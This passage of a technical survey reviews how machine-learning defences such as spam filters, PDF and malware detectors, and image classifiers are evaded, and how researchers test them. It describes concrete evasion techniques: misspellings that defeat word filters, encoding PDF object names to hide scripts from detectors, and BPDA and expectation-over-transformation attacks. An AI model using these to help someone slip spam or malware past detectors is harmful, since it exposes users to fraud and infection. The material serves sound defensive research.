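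The filter belonged to the same family as Graham's. It used 500 words as features and was about 91% accurate on ordinary test mail. In some randomly chosen tasks, the researchers added noise by flipping each of the filter's decisions with a probability of 10%.

Noise made the participants worse at getting spam past the filter. Their average score, rescaled to make the tasks comparable, was 26.87 against the plain filter and 20.29 against the noisy one. The plain filter blocked 77% of attempts and the noisy one 82%. That gap understates the effect, because most decisions were blocks, so flipping a tenth of all decisions would by itself have let more spam through. If participants had written the same emails for both filters, the noisy one would have blocked only about 72% (0.9 × 77% + 0.1 × 23%). For it to block 82%, its underlying rule must have marked about 90% of the emails as spam before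 any flips. The participants wrote worse emails because the flipped decisions had misled them about what worked.

The researchers' statistical model of the noisy tasks gave a similar result. A flipped decision multiplied the odds of a block on the next attempt by more than 20, and each flip multiplied the odds on all later attempts by about 1.5. Participants facing noise also made slightly fewer edits, about 46 per attempt instead of 48.

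A mail service could hardly use 10% noise, however, because it would lower the filter's accuracy on ordinary mail from 91% to about 83% and block a tenth of the legitimate emails that the filter used to deliver. Ke and colleagues recommend a small amount of noise and leave the designer to decide how much. Their participants also worked by hand and had only 20 attempts. But a program could send each version of an email several times and average out noise that is redrawn each time, as attackers do with randomised image defences.

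The experiment also bears on how many features to keep. Participants scored lower on emails that had a larger share of their words among the filter's 500 features. According to the statistical model, the odds of an email being blocked roughly doubled if the filter used another tenth of its words. This is weaker evidence than the noise result, because the researchers assigned the noise at random but not the share of words, and the ten emails may differ in many other ways that make them hard to disguise.

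Synonyms made up less than 3% of all edits. Over 45% replaced one or two characters in a word. Some of these were coincidental, since many short words differ by only a letter or two, but more than a fifth of the two-character replacements produced strings that are in no dictionary. Misspellings are harder to merge than synonyms because no thesaurus can list them all. The engineer would need a rule, such as treating strings one letter apart as the same word, and that rule would also merge "cash" with "cast".

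Participants scored higher against the plain filter when the formula did not penalize substitutions (30.06 compared with 24.02). The difference almost disappeared against the noisy filter, where participants also used fewer substitutions, perhaps because they couldn't tell which ones had worked.

### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

One remedy for feature selection that ignores the attacker is to simulate him while choosing features. Li and Vorobeychik offered a more elaborate method of this kind alongside merging. It treats the problem as a game in which the defender sets the weights and each attacker responds with the evasion that takes the least effort, and penalises unnecessary features. It beat the alternatives on all three datasets, and it kept more features as the attackers' query budgets grew. But it was too slow for most real filters. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016),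 in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, acknowledge that it can handle only 10 to 30 features, and they turned to retraining on simulated attacks instead.

Zhang and colleagues kept closer to ordinary feature selection. For each candidate set of features θ, they estimated the classifier's accuracy on unaltered items, G(θ), and its security, S(θ). Security is the average number of changes that an attacker needs to turn a malicious item into one that passes. They looked for the set that maximises

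G(θ) + λS(θ)

where λ sets how much accuracy the defender will trade for security. Trying every set is impossible, so the method starts with no features and adds one at a time. At each step it tries every remaining feature, retrains the classifier, attacks it, and keeps the feature that gives the best total. It can also run in reverse, starting with all the features and removing one at a time.

They tested this on 500 word features from a large collection of real email. They chose λ so that detection of unaltered spam would fall by no more than one percentage point, and compared the filters at settings that blocked 1% of legitimate mail. Without an attack, the new filters did about as well as conventional ones. When attackers changed up to 20 words, the new filters caught significantly more spam than the conventional ones at every list length the researchers report.

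The advantage lasts only while the attacker can make few changes. Zhang and colleagues also simulated a spammer who knew which words the filter used but not their weights. He trained a stand-in filter on 500 emails of his own and used it to plan his changes. He could still evade the real filter almost every time by altering up to 20 words in a message. A higher S(θ) means that evasion needs more edits, but whether that deters a spammer depends on how burdensome each edit is for him, and the method has to assume this.

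The method also requires a lot of computation. Choosing 100 words out of 500 by adding one at a time means evaluating 45,050 candidate sets, each with its own training runs and simulated attacks. Zhang and colleagues say the delay may not matter, because feature selection usually happens before the system goes into use. Across 200 filters, they found almost no correlation between how evenly a filter spread its weights and the number of changes an attacker needed. They had hoped to use evenness as a faster substitute for the simulated attacks, on the theory that a filter with no dominant words is harder to fool.

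On malicious PDFs, where the simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them, the method again usually did better than conventional feature selection. The results varied more, though, and many of the differences were not statistically significant when the attacker knew the classifier fully. The method did better mainly by choosing keywords that were more frequent in malicious files than in harmless ones, because the attacker could not reduce those counts.

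### Features that an attack cannot do without

This suggests building a detector on features the attacker has to leave in place. Tong and colleagues call a feature *conserved* if changing it alone stops the attack from working. A PDF that attacks the reader's computer through a script needs an object that contains the script and usually another that starts it, but it doesn't need a particular title or page layout.

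The researchers altered malicious files and checked in a sandbox whether they still did harm. They found 8 conserved features among SL2013's 6,087, 7 among Hidost's 961, and 4 among the 135 used by a version of PDFRate that records only whether each property is present. Ordinary statistics don't identify these features well. When the researchers used a standard selection method to reduce SL2013's list to eight features, only three were conserved, and EvadeML easily evaded the resulting detector. Scripts and page lists also occur in many harmless files, so they don't separate malicious files from harmless ones well, whereas a missing author's name may separate them very well until an attacker adds one.

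A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features withstood EvadeML on all 100 test files. But at a setting that flagged 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malicious ones, which is too many for practical use.

It also works only if the attack needs the feature and the detector notices the feature wherever it occurs. The PDF standard lets a file spell the name of an object with numeric codes for its letters, so that a PDF reader still recognises "JavaScript" but a program searching for that word finds nothing. Tong and colleagues rewrote seven such names in their malicious files, and the PDFRate version with only conserved features then caught none of them, although the scripts were all still there. Decoding the names before counting them would prevent this evasion. Another attack hid scripts at positions in the tree that SL2013 and Hidost do not check, and evaded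 their conserved-feature versions in a fair share of cases.

Conserved features were more useful for guiding retraining than as a detector's only features. The researchers kept all the features and retrained each detector on simulated attacks that could change anything except the conserved ones. SL2013's success rate against EvadeML rose from 16% to 87%, and Hidost's from 2% to 100%. Retraining without this restriction reached only 62% and 70%, apparently because the detectors were learning from attacks that no working file could carry out. The retrained PDFRate still caught 98% of the attacks that used disguised names. Retraining changes the weights, so it is more than an input-level repair, but it uses the same knowledge of what an attack needs.

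### Scores that can only rise

An engineer who cannot say which features an attack needs may still know in which direction the attacker can move them. A malware author who deletes code from his program may break it, but he can add any amount of harmless code that never runs. A classifier is *monotone* if raising a feature can never lower its score:

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

For a filter that adds up word weights, this means having no negative weights. Suppose the four-word filter also had weights of −1 for "agenda" and "minutes". A spammer could get "free money" delivered by adding both words, which would lower its score from 4 to 2. Without negative weights, the score stays at 4 however many innocent words he adds. But a legitimate email about free rooms and a money item on the agenda would now score 4 too, because "agenda" no longer lowers the score. The monotone filter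 also still delivers "fr3e money", since removing words is as easy for a spammer as adding them. Monotone classifiers therefore suit malware better than spam.

*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), from the security company Kaspersky Lab, applies the idea to logs of what a program does while it runs. Each new line in the log can only raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so an alarm stays on once it is raised. The monotone model lost some accuracy on complete logs. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that an earlier monotone malware classifier had a 13% drop in detection rate. It proposes weaker conditions that protect only the classification of malicious files, and only against insertions in particular parts of the PDF tree.

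Both the classifier and its features have to be monotone, and many common features are not. *Against All Odds* (2020), which describes the winning defence in a malware evasion competition, warns that normalising features can undo the protection. For example, if 40 of a program's 100 commands are suspicious and the attacker adds 100 harmless ones, the suspicious share drops from 40% to 20%. A monotone classifier may then lower its score, even though the attacker removed nothing.

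Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, measured how much this matters on Windows malware. They ran eight automated attacks, each for up to 60 seconds, on 200 malicious programs that a detector had caught, and counted how many it kept detecting throughout. With EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features that includes many proportions, monotone decision trees kept detecting 73.5% of the programs and ordinary trees 75%, so requiring monotonicity didn't help. With 40 hand-picked features that are hard to lower automatically, such as the number of sections in the file, the monotone trees kept detecting all the programs.

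The monotone trees were less accurate than ordinary trees. Gimenez and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a random malicious program scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. On the hand-picked features, monotone trees scored 76.2%, while ordinary trees scored 92.3% and still caught 99% of the malware. Most of the benefit in this test therefore came from the choice of features. The researchers also selected features automatically, keeping only the EMBER features that none of 1,033 example attacks had lowered. Ordinary trees then scored 93.8%, monotone trees scored 86.7%, and no attack succeeded against either. However, these were general-purpose attacks under a short time limit. Some additions to a program can still make it look less malicious to an ordinary classifier, and an attacker with more time might find them.

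Gimenez and colleagues also developed a way to merge features without a prepared list of equivalents. Windows has interchangeable commands for opening a file, and an attacker who replaces one with another changes the count of each but not their sum. Their system, ERDALT, learns such sums from examples of attacks and feeds them to a monotone neural network. It was 93% accurate and still detected 96% of the malware, compared with 91.6% and 82% for an ordinary network. ERDALT learns only the substitutions in its examples, so an unfamiliar one may still get past it, like the unlisted spelling in the spam filter.

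Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro ran a much larger test in *More Is Never Less* (November 2026), using 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained detectors on the first year, updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for the last 30 months. Their attackers inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. Even an attacker who picked the pieces blindly evaded the non-monotone detectors 62% of the time on average. The table shows the results when the attacker knew the whole detector. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

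| Type of detector | F1 without attack, ordinary | F1 without attack, monotone | Detected malware that then evaded, ordinary | Detected malware that then evaded, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5 | 23.6 | 100% | 0% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets and its ordinary counterpart | 48.1 | 38.4 | 96.5% | 0% |

MalSets, the researchers' own design, loses less accuracy because it restricts less of the model. An ordinary detector adds up the evidence from all the features, so enough harmless ones can cancel a malicious one. MalSets computes 200 numbers for every feature in the app and keeps only the largest value of each:

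rⱼ(S) = max φⱼ(s) over all features s in the app S

Adding a feature cannot lower any of the 200 maxima. The final score is a sum of these maxima with weights that are never negative, so adding a feature cannot lower the score either, and the network that computes φ needs no restriction. When Herzog and colleagues restricted only the last layer of the older neural network, F1 fell from 37.5 to 17.5 and the attacker still succeeded every time.

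MalSets also uses every feature string in an app, including strings that first appeared after training. The other detectors in the comparison followed the usual practice of keeping a fixed list, here 10,000 strings, and dropping the rest. A short list is especially harmful to a monotone detector. If a harmless app contains all the listed features of a malicious one, the detector has to score it at least as high as the malicious one. Herzog and colleagues report that this problem affects 32% of malware when the list is limited to 10,000 strings, 14% when it is limited to 100,000 and 3% when there is no limit.

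Whether MalSets is worth losing ten points of F1 depends on how many malware authors adapt. When none did, the unrestricted detector was clearly better. The researchers then had every malware author attack, and included the altered apps in the monthly updates so that the detectors could learn from them. The unrestricted detector's F1 fell to 36.7, and to 30.3 when the attackers also made their apps look harmless enough to avoid selection for human labelling. MalSets scored 38.4 in both cases.

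All these attackers could only add features. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that malware authors can also remove or disguise features, but they did not test this. If a malware author can hide a suspicious command from the program that extracts the features, as Tong and colleagues did with the names in their PDFs, a monotone classifier's score can fall like any other classifier's.

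## Fixed transformations of the input

A monotone score doesn't protect against attackers who alter photographs, because they can raise or lower any pixel value. Their main limit is how much they can change the image (the perturbation budget), so engineers have tried to erase small changes before the image reaches the classifier.

### How a small change might disappear

Rounding to 3 bits, as in the earlier example, erases any change that stays inside one of its bins of 32 brightness values.

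JPEG compression also rounds, but it rounds the strengths of patterns instead of pixel values. It describes each eight-by-eight block of pixels as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine grid, then divides each pattern's strength by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. At a medium quality setting, the steps for brightness run from about 10 for some coarse patterns to over 100 for the finest, because people barely notice fine detail. A faint, grainy perturbation consists largely of weak fine patterns, and most of these round to zero.

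Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average or median of its neighbourhood. Suppose an attacker raises and lowers alternate pixels by 4 in a chessboard pattern. A three-by-three window then contains five changes in one direction and four in the other, so averaging shrinks the change from 4 to about 0.4. But if the attacker raises all nine pixels by 4, the average still rises by 4.

A more ambitious repair redraws the whole image with a generative model, which has learned from many clean images to produce new ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes two early examples. PixelDefend searches for an image close to the input that its model estimates to be highly probable. Defense-GAN's generator turns a list of numbers into an image, and the system searches for the list whose image best matches the input. Both systems assume that attacked images lie just outside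 the range of natural images and that redrawing moves them back into it.

### What rounding does to the attacker's push

Take bins 32 wide and an attacker who may change each pixel value by 4, and suppose that the values fall evenly across each bin. He raises them all by 4. In the bin from 96 to 127, only the values from 124 to 127 cross into the next bin, so 28 of every 32 pixels come out as if he had done nothing. But each pixel that crosses moves by a full 32. The average shift is therefore

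(4 / 32) × 32 = 4

which is what it would have been without rounding. Wider bins don't help, because the width cancels. With bins of 64, half as many pixels cross and each moves twice as far.

The same holds for the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues analysed. Suppose the input has 150,000 values on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average weight size is 0.01. Pushing each value by 4 brightness levels then moves the score by about 23.5. After rounding, only about 18,750 values change, but each changes by 32 levels, so the score still moves by about 23.5 on average.

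This assumes that values are spread evenly within each bin. A patch of sky whose values all sit in the middle of a bin would not change, while a patch just below a bin's edge would change a lot. An attack made without regard to rounding may also fail, because rounding leaves only a coarse, patchy version of the pattern that the attacker tuned, mixed with rounding errors. The arithmetic shows only that rounding does not, in general, remove the attacker's ability to change the score.

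Rounding nevertheless stops a standard gradient attack. It is a step function, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it is undefined. The classifier's gradient is multiplied by this slope, which makes the gradient zero for every pixel. An attack that follows the gradient therefore never changes the image, and the tester records the classifier's ordinary accuracy as its accuracy under attack.

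### Obfuscated gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for defences whose design necessarily leaves an attacker without useful gradients. Rounding "shatters" the gradient by making it absent or wrong. A randomised defence gives a different gradient on each run, so a single sample is misleading. A defence that applies a neural network repeatedly can make the gradient shrink towards zero or grow without limit.

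For shattered gradients, they devised an attack called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. A program that computes gradients first runs the system forwards to get an output, then works backwards from the output to find how each input value affected it. The attacker keeps the real transformation g on the forward pass and replaces it with something smoother on the backward pass. If g returns an image close to the one it received, the simplest replacement is to treat g as if it did nothing, which gives it a slope of 1:

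∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x)

Against rounding, the attacker rounds the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the rounded image, uses it to adjust the unrounded image, and repeats. This treats rounding as having a slope of 1. The worked example suggests why that is reasonable, since the staircase rises by 32 for every 32 it runs, giving an average slope of 1. A single small adjustment may change nothing after rounding, but successive adjustments add up until some pixels cross an edge. Because each gradient is only approximately right, the attack often needs more steps than usual.

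If treating the transformation's slope as 1 is too crude, the attacker can train a neural network to imitate the transformation and use that network's gradients. The attacker should still use the real transformation in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in both the forward and backward passes, their attack on PixelDefend failed completely and their attack on another defence became many times less effective.

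### The defences of 2018

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that the ICLR machine learning conference had accepted that year. They left out those with mathematical guarantees and one meant only for attackers without access to the model. Eight of the nine were proposals for resisting white-box attacks, and the ninth was a method of detecting adversarial examples. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The team's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, within the perturbation budgets the defences' designers had chosen.

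The table gives results for defences that changed the input. The rows use different image collections and budgets, so they aren't comparable.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Best of five image transformations | over 60% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
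| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the column of a thermometer. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers hoped to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Because the encoding is a step function with no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues replaced it with a continuous approximation on the backward pass. Their attack cut accuracy to 1% with about half the original perturbation budget. A model that combined the encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. The encoding made the adversarially trained model less robust, apparently because the attack used during training was too weak to prepare it for a stronger one.

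*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* proposed the five image transformations: cropping and rescaling, rounding, JPEG compression, restoring an image after dropping random pixels, and quilting, which rebuilds the image from patches of clean ones. Treating the slope as 1 was enough to defeat rounding and JPEG compression. Defeating restoration and quilting also required averaging over their random choices. The designers had credited much of their success to the attacker not knowing those choices, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may hold up better if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it works.

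The PixelDefend paper dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical because it would take too much computation and its gradients would be too small to use. BPDA avoided both problems. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone.

Defense-GAN was the one partial success, still classifying 55% of attacked handwritten digits correctly. Athalye and colleagues showed that its generator could itself produce adversarial examples, images close to a real digit but misclassified. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would return these images unchanged, and its accuracy would be zero. The real version searches imperfectly and alters them slightly, which spoils many attacks. The 55% accuracy therefore came from the imperfect search, and a better search might have lowered it.

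Two of the nine defences, both forms of adversarial training, did not obfuscate gradients. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce either one's accuracy below what its designers had reported.

### Rounding and compression in later tests

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, September 2026) tested similar transformations on a different kind of failure. In its system, a small model on a device answers when its confidence is high, meaning that its most probable label is well ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise sends the image to a large model in the cloud. The attacker makes images that keep the small model's confidence low, so that the device's requests clog the cloud service. Changes of up to 8 brightness levels raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%.

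The study tested twelve preprocessing settings in front of the device's model, each on 1,000 images. They included JPEG at three qualities, rounding to 7, 6 and 5 bits, a median filter, rounding combined with the filter, random noise and random resizing. Some appeared to help against an attack that did not account for the preprocessing. The strongest JPEG setting reduced the share of images sent to the cloud to 85.6%. When the attacker included the preprocessing in the search, using BPDA for the fixed transformations, the share returned to at least 99.8% for all twelve settings.

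The rounding in these tests was mild. At 5 bits the bins are 8 wide, no wider than the attacker's budget, so a change of the full budget moves almost every value into the next bin. Even so, the stronger settings lowered the device's accuracy on unattacked images by up to 6.1 percentage points. They also raised the share of these images sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 points, because degrading an image makes the model less confident. This adds to the cloud load that the attacker wants to increase.

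Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, tested compression on ordinary image classification and found a type that is harder to defeat. They compared JPEG with learned compressors, which are neural networks trained to store an image in little space and rebuild it. Some are trained to keep each pixel close to the original. Others are trained for realism and invent plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where the original is lost. One compressor, CRDR, has an adjustable level of realism. The table shows accuracy on a standard set of 50,000 photographs, with a budget of 8 levels and ten attack steps.

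| Compressor | No attack | Attack that ignores the compressor | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 60.8% | 0.2% |
| Hyperprior (learned, low realism) | 78.7% | 27.2% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.1% | 8.6% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 57.4% | 21.2% |

A tester who attacked only the classifier would have rated JPEG the best of the four. An attack that treated JPEG as if it did nothing on the backward pass cut accuracy to 10%, and one that used a network trained to imitate JPEG cut accuracy to 0.2%.

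Hyperprior is a case of obfuscated gradients. An attacker with its exact gradients achieved nothing, leaving accuracy at 78.7%, while one who didn't know Hyperprior was there cut accuracy to 27%. Räber and colleagues confirmed that the exact gradients were useless by replacing them with random numbers, which made almost no difference to the attack.

High-realism CRDR is a more credible defense, although its ten-step accuracy overstates its robustness. On a subset of 5,000 images, its accuracy fell from 24% after 10 attack steps to 11% after 50 and 6% after 400. With a budget of 4 levels, however, it fell from 36% to 20% after 200 steps and only to 19% after 400, which suggests that more steps of this attack would reduce it little further. The low-realism version kept 8%. Räber and colleagues argue that the invented detail hides the attacker's changes and keeps the image natural enough for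 the classifier. A different attack may still be more effective, and they call for one. When they placed CRDR in front of eleven leading classifiers that were already robust, it lowered the accuracy of every one.

### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models take realism further. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. To purify an image x, a defender first mixes it with random noise z:

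x_noisy = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z

The model then removes the noise in many small steps, and the classifier labels the result. If pixel values run from −1 to 1 and α is 0.9, the added noise has a typical size of 0.32. An attacker's change of 8 brightness levels is only about 0.06, so the noise should overwhelm it.

The choice of α is a compromise, because more noise covers more of the perturbation but also more of the picture. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) explains that with too much noise, the model may lose details that identify the object or even redraw it as something else. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that accuracy on clean images fell as the diffusion process got longer, while short processes were easier to attack.

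DiffPure (2022) is the best-known defence of this type. In its designers' tests on a standard set of small colour photographs, it achieved 70.6% accuracy under attack with a budget of 8 levels. These tests used approximate gradients, because the usual method of computing exact ones stores the intermediate calculations of every denoising step and runs out of memory. *ADBM* (2024) judged this and other early adaptive tests insufficient.

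Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, got exact gradients by saving only the image after each step. Their program then works backwards, recalculating one step at a time from the saved image, taking its gradient and discarding the intermediate values. This roughly doubles the computing time, but memory use no longer grows with the number of steps. DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell to about 43%, and that of a related diffusion defence to 35%. A defence that purifies images with an energy-based model, another kind of generative model, had a reported accuracy of 55%, but Du and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a slightly modified version to 6%.

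BPDA is a poor test of these defences. In the same study, DiffPure kept 86% accuracy against BPDA, twice what it kept against exact gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that this is because diffusion models substantially change even a clean image, whereas smoothing and JPEG return nearly the image they received, so a slope of 1 is nearly correct for them. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), a defence for detectors of faked speech, used BPDA with averaging for its adaptive test because exact gradients require so much computation, so its results may overstate the protection.

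Tests can also make a purifier look weaker than it is. Because the noise is random, the same image may fool the classifier on one run and not on the next, so an attack that stops at its first success counts some images that usually fail to fool the classifier. *DiffAttack* reported cutting DiffPure's accuracy to 47%. When Du and colleagues reran that attack and tested each saved image on fifty new purifications, accuracy was 62%.

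The right way to count errors depends on how many tries the attacker gets. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports that DiffPure kept 17% accuracy if one error in ten purifications counts as a success for the attacker, and 39% if the defender purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote. The 39% is a real gain over an undefended classifier and not far below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training on the same image collection with the same budget, though the networks and samples differed.

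It is doubtful how much of this comes from cleaning the image. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the random numbers in advance and found that the models could not really remove the perturbation and had relied on randomness to mislead the attacker. Kassis and colleagues give a theoretical reason. The denoiser is itself a neural network, so an attacker with correct gradients can make it produce an image that the classifier gets wrong. This breaks the assumption that the denoiser always returns a natural image of the right object.

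They also built an attack suited to the defence. Noise easily masks changes that differ sharply from one pixel to the next, so they used adjustable filters to spread their changes smoothly over neighbouring pixels. Even with majority voting, DiffPure's accuracy dropped to about 3% on the small photographs and to zero on larger ones. The attack limits an estimate of how different the original and altered images look to a person, not the change to each pixel, so it doesn't refute a claim about changes of up to 8 levels. But a real attacker has no reason to stay within 8 levels if people don't notice the difference.

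Designers still overestimate their defences because the attacks they test against omit part of the gradient. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise, using the input only as guidance, and its reported accuracy under attack was above 92%. Kassis and colleagues found that computing the gradient through the guidance requires second derivatives, which standard software leaves out unless the programmer requests them. With these included, and without the smooth attack, accuracy under majority voting fell to between 26% and 28%.

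*TARO*, from May 2026, combines denoised images from several noise levels, taking the overall structure from the noisier ones and the details from the others. Its designers, Wesego and Rooshenas, tested it with gradients through the whole process and with the attacks from *DiffBreak*. They report better accuracy than earlier purifiers against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but it was less effective against attacks that limit the total change. Räber and colleagues note that an earlier improvement to DiffPure was tested only against the attack that had beaten its predecessor.

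### When a system ignores too much

A transformation that erases the attacker's small changes will also erase other small differences, some of which matter. Suppose a medical scan shows a faint shadow at brightness 120 against tissue at 100. Rounding to 3 bits puts both in the same bin, so no classifier that receives the rounded scan can detect the shadow.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, define two opposite errors. Let f(x) be the system's answer and O(x) the answer that people would give, and let x* be a slightly altered version of x, which the system got right. The familiar adversarial example exploits excessive sensitivity:

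f(x*) ≠ f(x), although O(x*) = O(x)

The opposite error is excessive invariance:

f(x*) = f(x), although O(x*) ≠ O(x)

In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a system trained to ignore changes of that size still classifies the image as a 3.

No choice of budget can remove both errors, because the size of a change in pixels doesn't reliably match how much it changes the meaning. Shifting a digit slightly to one side can alter more pixels than turning a 3 into a 5. A system that ignores every change up to the size of that shift will also miss the change from 3 to 5, while a system that ignores only smaller changes may still misclassify the shifted digit.

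To measure the effect, Tramèr and colleagues made altered digits and asked 40 people to label them. An automated method took the most similar image of another digit, shifted or rotated it to match, and changed the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. No pixel could change by more than 0.4 of the range from black to white. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a new label, which happened for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

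They then tried these images on a model whose designers had proved that, for 87% of the test digits, no change within the same limit could alter its correct answer. The model agreed with people on 63% of the automated images and only 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was sound, but it assumed that changes of that size never alter the right answer. On the images that had changed people's minds, an undefended network did better than every robust model they compared.

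A limit of 0.4 is very large, about 102 brightness levels, and the usual limit of 8 levels for photographs carries much less risk. But the problem also occurs with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25 levels reliably misled people about small photographs, while some defences are designed to ignore changes of 32 levels.

A distance measure that matched human judgement would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, since anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled example. As a partial remedy, they trained models on digits they had also rotated and shifted. These models agreed with people more often, but those trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

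## Random transformations of the input

An attacker can test a perturbation against a fixed transformation in advance, because the transformation changes the same image in the same way every time. If the system instead picks a transformation at random when the image arrives, the attacker has to finish the perturbation without knowing which one it will pick, and so can't tune the perturbation to it.

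Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tried random resizing and padding in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. Their system resizes a 299-pixel-wide image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position on a blank square 331 pixels wide. This gives 12,528 possible versions of each image. The classifier needs no retraining. The randomness caused errors on only 0.7% to 2.7% of 5,000 photographs that all four test networks had labelled correctly.

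The defence seemed to work well against attackers who ignored it. Under a strong attack that adjusts the image over many steps, random resizing and padding raised one network's accuracy from 0% to 96.9%. The defence helped less against a simpler attack that takes one large step, raising accuracy from 33% to only 52%. Xie and colleagues argue that a many-step attack tailors its changes to one network and one image position, so a small shift makes them less effective. In a 2017 contest, their system combined with adversarial training came second of 107 teams, while adversarial training alone came 56th.

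They saw that a better attacker would prepare for every version at once, but called this "computationally impossible" with so many of them.

### Optimising the average

The attacker can prepare for a sample of versions instead, much as a pollster questions a thousand voters and not the whole country. The method is called expectation over transformation, or EOT. It comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who wanted to make objects that fool a classifier from any camera angle. Let T be the distribution from which the system draws its transformation t, and J the classifier's error on the correct label y. The attacker's problem is then

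maximise E_{t∼T}[J(f(t(x′)), y)] over all x′ within the perturbation budget

where E is the average over draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so at each step he draws m transformations and changes the image by

α · sign[(1/m) · Σⱼ ∇J(f(tⱼ(x′)), y)]

where α is the step size.

Suppose a defence picks one of three transformations with equal probability, and the label changes if the score rises by at least 1. One perturbation raises the score by 5 under the first transformation but lowers it by 4 under the other two, for an average of −1. Another raises it by 2 under all three. An attacker who optimises against the first transformation alone will choose the first perturbation and succeed a third of the time. An attacker who optimises the average over all three will choose the second, which always works. So the defence is safe only if no perturbation within the attacker's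 budget works under all three transformations.

Athalye and colleagues found that perturbations that survive random transformations are common. They altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen wrong label, and tested each under 1,000 random combinations of rotation, rescaling, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern, which the classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2. A wider range of transformations generally required larger changes to the image, so randomness does make the attack somewhat harder when the size of those changes is limited.

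Xie and colleagues' strongest attack on random resizing and padding optimised the image against a small, fixed set of resized and padded versions. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports that this overfitted the image to that set. An attack that drew new versions at every step defeated the defence completely, even when it counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier on all ten random draws.

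### Ordinary attacks on random defences

Researchers came to treat EOT as necessary against any random defence. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by rerunning five earlier attacks with one random draw per step (m = 1) instead of an average over several. An attacker has to compute one gradient per draw, so the total computation is the number of steps times the number of draws per step.

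| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Success | Gradients without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping, with a vote over 30 crops | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Random pruning of the network's units | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-Winners Take All | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| The Odds are Odd | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

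Strictly speaking, only the first two are random transformations of the input. k-Winners Take All isn't random, but the earlier attack on it averaged over random points near the image to get a usable gradient.

Gao and colleagues conclude that ordinary attacks suffice if they take more and smaller steps, but that describes only the last two rows. The attack on cropping took smaller steps but no more of them, the attack on pruning changed only the averaging, and the attack on resizing and padding succeeded with a fifth as many steps of the same size. If anything, this makes the result worse for the defences, since it took only 200 gradient computations to break the one whose designers had called a full attack impossible.

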